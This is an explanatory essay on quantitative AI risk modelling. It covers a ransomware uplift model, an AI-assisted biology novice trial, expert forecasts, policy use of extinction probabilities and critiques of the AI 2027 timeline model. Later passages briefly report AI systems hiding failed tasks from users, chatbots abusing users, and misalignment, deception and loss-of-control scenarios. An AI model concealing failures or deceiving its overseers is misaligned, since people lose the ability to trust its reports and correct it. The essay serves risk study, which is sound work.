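Even a recorded frequency is reliable only for events similar to those on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI, as one can for deaths in terrorist attacks. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and the extrapolation would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. It would also be based on today's AI, while the worry is about the AI of later decades and how society will respond to it.

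A record with no disasters still gives some information about the risk. If a disaster had a 6% chance of happening each year, there would be only a 5% chance of getting through 50 years without one, so 50 quiet years suggest that the annual risk was lower than that. We can't use them to work out whether it was 1% or 0.001%, or whether AI has changed it since.

### Ransomware without AI

Cybercrime has a longer record than AI catastrophe, so modellers can start from real attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Many of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. They first estimated the damage from each kind of attack without AI, then the uplift, which is how much more the attackers could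 do with AI help.

In one of the nine, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small company through a flaw in its website or another public-facing system. They copy its files, encrypt the originals, and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues calculate the yearly damage as

groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

Their best estimates are 10 groups, 200 attempts a year by each group, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplied together, these give about $102 million of damage a year.

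Murray and colleagues estimated that there were 10 groups by starting with 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else and share the proceeds. They got the 700 partly by extrapolating from LockBit, a gang that had 193 affiliates at its height. They assumed that 200 of the 700 were groups of the right size and skill, and that 40% of those attack companies this small, which leaves 80. About 40% of attackers both steal and encrypt files, which leaves 32, and 29% get in through this kind of flaw, which leaves about 10. Some of these figures come from industry reports and others are guesses, so they gave a range of 1 to 40 groups. Changing only the number of groups from 1 to 40 raises the total from about $10 million to $410 million.

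The number of attempts was harder to estimate because failed attacks are seldom recorded. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 attempts a year from the group's working hours and 400 from the income needed to keep its members motivated. For a third estimate, they started from evidence that each person succeeded three or four times a year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that is about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for the group. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they trusted the estimate from working hours most.

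They estimate the chance of success by splitting the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Nine of the steps can fail. The attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running their software, a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on until they have encrypted the files. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the attack succeeds.

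These choices are not fully consistent. At a 6.4% success rate, 200 attempts a year produce about 13 successes, while the calculation from past successes implied 35. From a record of successes, a modeller can work out the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, but not either one separately. Anyone who estimates the two separately should therefore multiply them and compare the result with the record.

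The damage per success is $650,000 for recovery plus a ransom that averages $165,000 across all victims, since about 30% of them pay and the average payment is $550,000. Murray and colleagues checked the ransom figure against known payments. By their estimates, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member. If the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates all earned about that much, ransoms worldwide would total around $600 million. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million, which is reassuringly close. But this checks only the income per criminal, not the estimate of 10 groups, which has the widest range of any input.

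### From test scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues measured AI's abilities with two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. They then asked experts conditional questions, such as how likely the attackers would be to get in if they had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

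Each uncertain input depends on only one of the tests. BountyBench is a reasonable match for breaking in, because its tasks involve exploiting real software. Cybench is a much weaker match for ransom negotiations. Murray and colleagues chose it because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker encrypts the files, but they acknowledged that neither test was ideal for this.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their reasons online and estimated again, a method called a Delphi study. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten inputs, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for this scenario only. For the others, they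 prompted an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such simulated panels because they are cheap, fast and easy to rerun, and because the AI may have learned much of the published evidence. But five personas played by one AI share the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

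The simulated experts also answered the ransomware questions. This table shows their most likely values for the main inputs, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Input | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that can do every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
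| Running their software | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

No single input changes dramatically, but the changes multiply. If we multiply the most likely value of every input, as Murray and colleagues did for the baseline, the yearly damage rises from $102 million to about $260 million with the AI of October 2025. It rises to about $590 million, nearly six times the baseline, with AI that can do every task.

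Those products ignore the ranges, so Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation that includes them. Each run drew all its inputs from a single expert, so a pessimistic estimate for one step was usually paired with a pessimistic estimate for the next. This avoids the mistake in the MTAIR model, which mixed one reviewer's high estimates with another's low ones. The simulated damage ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion a year with AI that can do every task.

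The most common result with the AI of October 2025 was about $103 million, almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. This doesn't mean that AI makes no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, in which a few very high totals pull the average far above the peak, while the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together.

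### How far to trust the cyberattack models

The results depended heavily on whether the experts were human or simulated. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as attempts or damage, were up to 70% lower. The human panel therefore predicted a much larger increase in total damage, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Some of the human estimates were also odd. One expert estimated an input at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

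According to the simulated experts, the AI of October 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Their explanation was that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

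For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $10 million but could be anything from zero to $100 million. The average is $23 million. A simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely damage to $12 million, but gives a range of only $5 million to $20 million. The average falls to $12 million, although the expert believes that AI makes the attack worse.

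The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write convincing personal emails. But neither test measures how well an AI deceives people, so this result depends almost entirely on the simulated experts' general knowledge. The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve in response, both of which raise the estimates.

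Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let other experts say which ones are wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents their approach as one of two methods for modelling risks from AI. The other uses a network of linked probabilities to set limits on acceptable risk.

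### A trial with laboratory novices

Murray and colleagues would prefer to measure uplift directly by comparing attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. But such trials are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't ask a government's best hackers to steal from a defence contractor.

Biologists can run a safer version in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The novices attempted practical synthetic biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. The few earlier hands-on studies of this kind had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

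In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of the others (about five of 76). Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success at a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

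Because so few people finished, the trial can rule out only a very large effect on the whole sequence. If AI had raised the true completion rate to 20%, the chance of four or fewer people finishing would have been about one in 4,000. If AI had doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, that chance would have been about one in ten. A modeller can therefore conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial is weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate.

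The estimate for single tasks also needs care. Suppose a plot requires three such tasks and an unaided novice has a 30% chance at each, which gives a 2.7% chance of completing all three. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 raises the total to 7%. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 1.4 gives 1% and 49%. Reporting the 49% would ignore the trial's main outcome, in which hardly anyone with AI help finished a whole sequence. When a trial measures both single steps and the whole sequence, the modeller should check the estimates for the steps against the result for the sequence.

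The trial also tests an assumption in many risk models, that scores on capability tests convert directly into uplift. Language models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, so anyone relying on this assumption would have expected much better results from the AI group. Novices may not know what to ask, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

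A modeller can use the trial as a starting point, but later models may be more helpful than those tested, so any estimate for a 2026 model also needs a judgement about how much the technology has improved. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, or how much it helps with the parts of a plot that happen outside the laboratory.

### Asking the experts

No trial covers the whole path from AI to an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If these estimates are right, those abilities raise the expected number of deaths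 from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

The experts started from a test score, like the ones in the ransomware model, and had to imagine everything that follows from it. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to lower the part of their estimate that depends on novices gaining laboratory skills. It provides little evidence about more capable attackers, so it doesn't refute the 1.5%.

A modeller should also be careful not to attribute the whole increase to that one ability. If AI matches the best virologists, it has probably improved in other ways too, and some of the extra risk may come from those improvements. Removing the virology knowledge from a language model might then reduce the risk by less than the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked for forecasts under various safeguards, which are a more direct way to estimate what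 a safeguard would achieve.

Other studies cover many more risks but collect less detail on each. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports experts' estimates of how severe the harm from each risk would be and how likely it is to be catastrophic. A modeller can use these estimates to see which dangers experts worry about, but can't tell from an overall probability which steps a respondent had in mind.

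The result can also depend on who happens to reply. Suppose 21 people answer a question about existential risk. Eleven agree with the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, whose final estimate was 0.12%, and ten agree with the median concerned participant, whose final estimate was 20%. The median answer is 0.12%. If a concerned person replies in place of one sceptic, the median jumps to 20%. The mean moves only from 9.6% to 10.5%, but both means are far from what either group believes.

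### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that good probabilities usually come from past frequencies or accepted theory. An insurer can count car accidents, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgement, as in Carlsmith's chain, and the two warn that putting a number on speculation makes it look more rigorous than it is.

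A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem, because it consists mostly of more ordinary events. Suppose someone assigns a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters. The chance that none will happen is 61% if the forecasts are right, and 99.5% if the true chance of each disaster is 0.01%. Seeing no disasters therefore does little to distinguish a good forecaster from one whose estimates are a hundred times too high.

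The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety policy costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $100 trillion. Counting only money, the policy is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it may think the risk is lower than that, or may doubt that the policy would work. Either way, it has relied on an estimate that others can criticise only if it is stated.

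This is a good argument for writing the number down, but it doesn't make the number accurate. The accuracy the government needs depends on the policy. The median sceptic's 0.12% and the median concerned participant's 20% are both well above 0.02%, so the two could agree on the $10 billion policy. If a policy with the same effect cost $5 trillion, the risk would have to exceed 10% to justify it, so they would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive or restrictive policies. They recommend policies that make sense over a range of possible risks, and a modeller can help find such policies by calculating each one's threshold.

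Experts also don't have to express their uncertainty as a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but recommends other ways to represent what experts don't know. For instance, an expert could put the risk between 1% and 30% without calling any value in that range more likely than another. A policymaker would then know that the expert's estimate supports the $10 billion policy but doesn't settle the argument over the $5 trillion one.

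Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute. A 1975 study estimated the probability of serious accidents at American reactors. It drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But critics could see which data and assumptions to attack, and the industry went on to use and improve the method. This is encouraging for people who publish rough numbers about AI, although nuclear engineers could look up how often pumps and valves failed, and nobody has comparable records of AI systems seeking power.

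### What the European Union asks of developers

The European Union already asks AI companies to model some of these risks. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

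The safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories commit to writing scenarios, gathering outside information, testing the AI model, modelling the risk, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also monitor the AI model after its release. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories should use their risk modelling to design their tests. The ransomware model shows how this could work, since it revealed that there was no suitable test for ransom negotiations.

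The Code doesn't require a calculation like SaferAI's, because signatories may give their estimates in words, such as "moderate" risk. This can be reasonable when the evidence is poor, but two companies could use the same word for risks that differ by a factor of ten, and outsiders couldn't tell.

In August 2025, METR (2025) published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based largely on the Code, with some sections left for companies to fill in. Real companies' frameworks have focused on capabilities. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), they set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each threshold, but don't measure the resulting risk. A company can therefore follow such a framework without knowing how much harm its safeguards prevent.

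Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), most structured work on AI scenarios has taken this form, and researchers have often developed it separately from work on estimating the numbers. The Code asks signatories to do both. How to do so is still under discussion. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the signatories' taskforce on how companies should forecast when their systems will reach higher levels of capability and identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

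## Checking a model

### Known cases

A reviewer can start by running the model on a case with a known outcome, which requires no new data. One example is the forum commenter's test of whether a model implies that a self-improving AI should have taken over in 1982.

Suppose a modeller assumes that whenever a program can improve itself, each improvement takes 10% less time than the one before. Programmers in 1982 already had compilers that could compile themselves. If the first improvement took a month, such a compiler would have made infinitely many improvements in 1/0.1 = 10 months. That didn't happen, so the assumption is false for some self-improving programs, and the modeller has to explain what makes a dangerous one different.

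Compilers may soon run out of things to improve, or people may have done most of the work in 1982. Either explanation adds a quantity that modellers can estimate for today's AI, such as the share of research it does. A modeller could also pass the test by starting the calculation in 2025, but then nothing in the model would explain why 2025 differs from 1982.

The same check works on other kinds of model. Breeding has given dairy farmers more milk, although Ely and Szentes's theorem might seem to imply that it would ruin their herds, since farmers can't see exactly how a cow divides its energy between calves and milk. Breeding has worked because farmers, like dog breeders, breed from the best animals instead of accepting any that looks normal.

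This check catches only large errors, because decades without a catastrophe are compatible with a small risk each year.

### Sensitivity analysis

The next check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. One example is the untested branch of the earlier probability tree about two racing companies, where the probabilities of three steps multiply to 4%. The ranges below are invented.

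| Step | Best guess | Total if this step is halved | Plausible range | Total across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company skips its tests | 50% | 2% | 40–60% | 3.2–4.8% |
| The AI is misaligned | 40% | 2% | 10–80% | 1–8% |
| People never regain control | 20% | 2% | 15–30% | 3–6% |

When a model's total is a plain product of its steps, changing any step by a given percentage changes the total by the same percentage, however large or small the step was. Halving any step, for example, halves the total. Equal percentage changes therefore can't show which step matters most.

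The range for misalignment is wide enough to change the total eightfold, while the ranges for the other two steps could change it by factors of 1.5 and 2. If the modeller could learn the true value of only one input, it should be the one for misalignment.

How much people can change a step also matters. Suppose a law would cut the chance of skipped tests from 50% to 5%, while the best available alignment research would cut the chance of misalignment from 40% to 30%. The law would reduce the total chance of catastrophe to 0.4% and the research only to 3%, even though we are much less certain about misalignment than about the tests.

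Once a model has branches, the same change to different steps can have different effects on the total. The full tree for this example also included a company that runs its tests and releases a misaligned AI anyway, which brought the total to 5%. Halving the chance of skipped tests reduces the total to 3.5%, while halving the chance that people never regain control reduces it to 2.5% because that step is on both branches.

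Changing one input at a time also misses what happens when several guesses are wrong together. With the guesses for all three steps at the top of their ranges, the total is 14.4%, compared with the 8% in the table. Guesses about steps that share a cause are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

One wrong input can make a large model's forecast badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power it would need with that of the human brain. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later verdict that she came close on chip prices and company spending but was wrong about algorithms. She assumed they would improve by 30% a year, and he put the true figure at about 200%. Over five years, the lower rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the higher one 243-fold.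 Her figure came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the simple gains. She had said she was least sure of this input, and a range that reflected her doubts would have shown readers how much the forecast depended on it.

### Rival structures

A sensitivity analysis varies the quantities already in the model, so it can't show whether the model has left one out. A reviewer has to build the model another way and compare the answers to find that out. A modeller with a background in health economics did this with Carlsmith's chain, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest.

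The modeller compared the chain to a hurdles race with AI as the only runner. AI clears each hurdle with some probability, and catastrophe follows if it clears them all. But a race is usually about who finishes first. In the rebuilt model, a "Race to End Humanity", AI competes with other disasters, such as nuclear war or an asteroid, and with researchers trying to solve alignment. If another disaster or a solution comes first, AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

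Each step in the race has a duration as well as a probability. The modeller drew the durations at random from a 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk, simulated the race thousands of times and counted the winners. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The modeller kept the probability of each step at its survey average to show that the change in structure alone had changed the result.

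The risk fell because the dates in the survey varied widely around their medians. About 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe, even though the median date for a solution (2060) was later than the median date for catastrophe (between 2054 and 2057). For example, suppose catastrophe is equally likely in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and alignment is equally likely in 2045, 2060 or 2075. The median date for alignment is five years after the median for catastrophe. But if the two dates are independent, alignment comes first in three of the nine equally likely combinations, so a 9% risk in a chain without dates falls to 6% in the race.

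Better numbers would not have exposed this problem. Even if everyone knew that the two medians were exactly 2055 and 2060, alignment would lose every time in a model with only those two dates. The chain also doesn't show what a delay would achieve. In the race model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have more time to work. Someone could put this lower risk into the chain by hand, but they would need something like the race model to calculate it.

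The 6.7% isn't necessarily more accurate than the 9.8%. Survey respondents who thought catastrophe unlikely may already have been counting on researchers to solve alignment in time, in which case including the race counts that possibility twice. Some of the probability also shifted to other disasters, so humanity's prospects improved by less than the drop suggests. The modeller acknowledged that some survey questions were ambiguous and that the model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely. The risk fell much further in a rough variant where an early, reliable test for misalignment was enough, since governments might then ban unsafe systems. Choosing between these model structures requires an argument about how people would solve alignment.

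### Grading *AI 2027*

A model can pass all these checks and still predict badly, so the reviewer should also look at its record. *AI 2027* contained many dated forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared those for 2025 with what had happened. The team scored each numerical forecast by how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, and found that overall progress ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

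The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October, four months later than the scenario's leading company. But its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.

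The overall grade depends on how these results are weighted. Seven of the 15 forecasts concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team, grading its own work, grouped the forecasts into categories and gave each category equal weight, which produced totals between 58% and 66%. Giving every forecast equal weight produces higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more generous. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put progress at about one month behind. This is closer to the team's grade than it sounds. The scenario was published in early April, so events forecast to take five months took six, which is 83% of the forecast pace.

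In August 2026, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The higher grade does not necessarily mean that events sped up, because the team also stopped grading some forecasts. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 computing forecasts. It also acknowledged new misses. For example, it saw no sign of China merging its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

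Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. A modeller therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always overestimate AI's abilities or always underestimate them.

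Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect human-level AI to take decades because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think the scores reveal little about progress towards it. According to the article, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize. People who disagree about how much the scores reveal could make the same correct forecasts for next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

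### titotal's critique of the timeline model

A model's record can mislead if a published graph misrepresents the model, as happened with *AI 2027*. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The *AI 2027* team's grading found that, at an 80% success rate, progress in 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace in the team's model but only 0.66 times the pace in a graph the team had published. The graph was wrong, so people who compared new AI systems with it were not testing the model.

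The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, had criticized that graph in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the team's forecast of when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. titotal found that no version of the model had produced the graph's curve. Lifland ran simulations to compare and agreed that the curve was not representative.

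titotal also ran the model backwards. It contains a formula for how much AI speeds up AI research, and according to this formula, research in 2025 was progressing 66% faster than in 2022. But one of the model's own forecasters had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The model had failed on a known case that its builders could have checked themselves.

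A stranger problem was that one version of the growth curve, to which the forecasters gave about 40% probability, becomes infinite after a fixed time, whatever its starting value. In this version, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As with the compiler, the times have a finite sum, here 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. When a Reddit user changed the starting value to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. On the basic curve, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which take 44 of the 45 months, and all later doublings happen in the last month.

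The 10% therefore matters far more than the starting point. The time horizon would take 90 months to become infinite at 5%, and 30 months at 15%. Yet the team had entered 10% as a fixed number, without giving a range or a reason.

When the team did test an input, it used too narrow a range. A second version of the model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the team put the best human performance at 1.5. The team assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, also tried 1.75 and 2.25, and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But all three values are above 1.5, and a value below that, such as 1.4, would have changed the forecast because AI would never match the best human. titotal also found that the simulation didn't use this calculation, because the forecasters had entered their own dates. Lifland replied that the calculation had informed those dates.

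Two curves that titotal fitted to METR's 11 data points matched them almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. The data up to 2025 could not show which structure was right.

### The reply and the rebuilt model

Lifland had checked titotal's draft for factual errors. He accepted some of the criticisms, promised to correct the write-up, and released a new version that gave a range for the 10% figure. The team still considered its model the least bad one available, and argued that publishing even a flawed model lets readers see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and gives others something to improve. titotal objected most to people making life decisions based on such a rough model. Some readers asked which better model they should use, since anyone planning a career has to assume something about the future.

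The team was right to publish its code, because titotal could not have found these errors without it and other readers could replace the assumptions they disliked. One reader, who wrote *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. But far more people saw the scenario than the code, and most of them could not have known how much depended on an unexplained 10%.

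*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes titotal's challenge but argues that in several places titotal demands too close a match with past data. This is a fair defence of a curve that misses a few early points, but a weaker defence of the formula for research speed, because the forecast depends on extending that formula into the future.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old version and moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This was the same part of the old model that had failed when titotal ran it backwards. The old model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

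By August 2026 the team could also estimate the date of automated coding from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that these two methods and the one based on time horizon gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, but he chose all of them himself, and the three methods share much of the same model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

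The dates moved again on 10 November 2026, when the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the update as a reaction to a new METR report. He agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also warned that small changes in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the predicted dates.

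### What the record can test

The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same story until the committee votes on whether to slow down, and every forecast the team has graded comes from that shared part. Even if all of those forecasts had been correct, they would not have helped us judge whether to expect extinction or survival.

A record of forecasting AI capabilities mainly tests predictions of when powerful AI will arrive, rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two people both give a 40% chance that it arrives by 2035. One thinks it would then have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 50%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.4% and 20%. If accurate forecasts persuade both to raise their chance of arrival by 2035 to 80%, their overall estimates double to 0.8% and 40%, but the second is still 50 times the first.

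Failed forecasts can be more informative than successful ones. If AI had moved at a tenth of the scenario's pace, a catastrophe around 2030 would look much less likely, whatever one thinks about alignment. But the slow pace would be evidence only against an early catastrophe, since the same events could still happen decades later.

Forecasts about AI's behaviour would test more of the path, but they are harder to grade. One reader of the grading pointed out that nobody can grade a claim such as "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately encouraged, but users had prompted only part of this incident, so the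 team couldn't decide whether it counted.

A modeller can avoid some of these disputes by predicting a number, such as how often, in a fixed set of tests, a new AI system will hide a failed task from its user. David Johnston's model could make such a prediction because it contains a rate of observed misbehaviour. There are no such numbers for a permanent loss of control, so reviewers have to judge that step by its assumptions and by how much the answer changes when those assumptions are replaced.

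## Using a model to choose research and spending

People can use a model to choose research even if they don't trust its estimate of the total risk. A funder comparing two projects only has to know which would probably reduce the risk more, and may be able to tell without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 30%.

### From a model to a list of projects

A funder can use the sensitivity analysis to find the steps that could change the total most, then ask whether research could change each one. In the tree for the two racing companies, a law could stop a company from skipping its tests, but another paper on alignment probably couldn't. The same reasoning applies to policies, such as the four that EleutherAI suggested comparing.

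The funder then looks for an observation that would help choose between rival models. For example, the model of a race between alignment and catastrophe differs from a plain chain of probabilities in that delaying AI helps, because researchers use the extra time. Someone could ask alignment researchers every year when they expect a solution. If the expected date gets a year later every year, the extra time is achieving little, and the race model overstates the benefit of delay.

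Finally, the funder looks for failure paths that nobody works on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one path carries a 4% risk and has 1,000 researchers, another carries a 1% risk and has 10, and each doubling of the researchers on a path cuts its risk by a tenth. Ten more people would cut the total risk by 0.1 percentage points if they joined the small group, but by only about 0.006 points if they joined the large one. Adding them to the small group would therefore reduce risk about 17 times as much, assuming that the early researchers on both paths are equally productive.

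### What an answer is worth

Sometimes the best project is research into which other project to choose. The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we answer a question before making it.

Suppose AI systems become misaligned for one of two reasons. In world A, which has a probability of 60%, the main cause is faulty feedback during training. In world B, the main cause is deception that good feedback doesn't prevent. A funder can afford one of two research agendas, and the table shows how many percentage points each would cut from the risk of catastrophe.

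| Choice | World A (60%) | World B (40%) | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda 1: improve the feedback | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Agenda 2: learn to detect deception | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Find out the world first, then choose | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |

Agenda 2 is slightly better on average, at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 points. A funder who knew in advance which world was real would choose agenda 1 in world A and agenda 2 in world B, for an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 points. Learning which world is real is therefore worth up to 1.8 points, more than two-thirds of agenda 2's average.

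The information is worth so much because the two agendas look almost equally good. Agenda 1 becomes the better bet once world A is more than 62.5% likely, so even a small piece of evidence could change the decision. If the funder were already 95% sure of world A, a definite answer would be worth only 0.25 points. It would be worth nothing if one agenda were better in both worlds.

Real studies are also sometimes wrong. If a study identifies the right world 80% of the time, the expected reduction is 3.64 points, so the study is worth 1.04 points. If it is right 60% of the time, it is worth 0.28 points.

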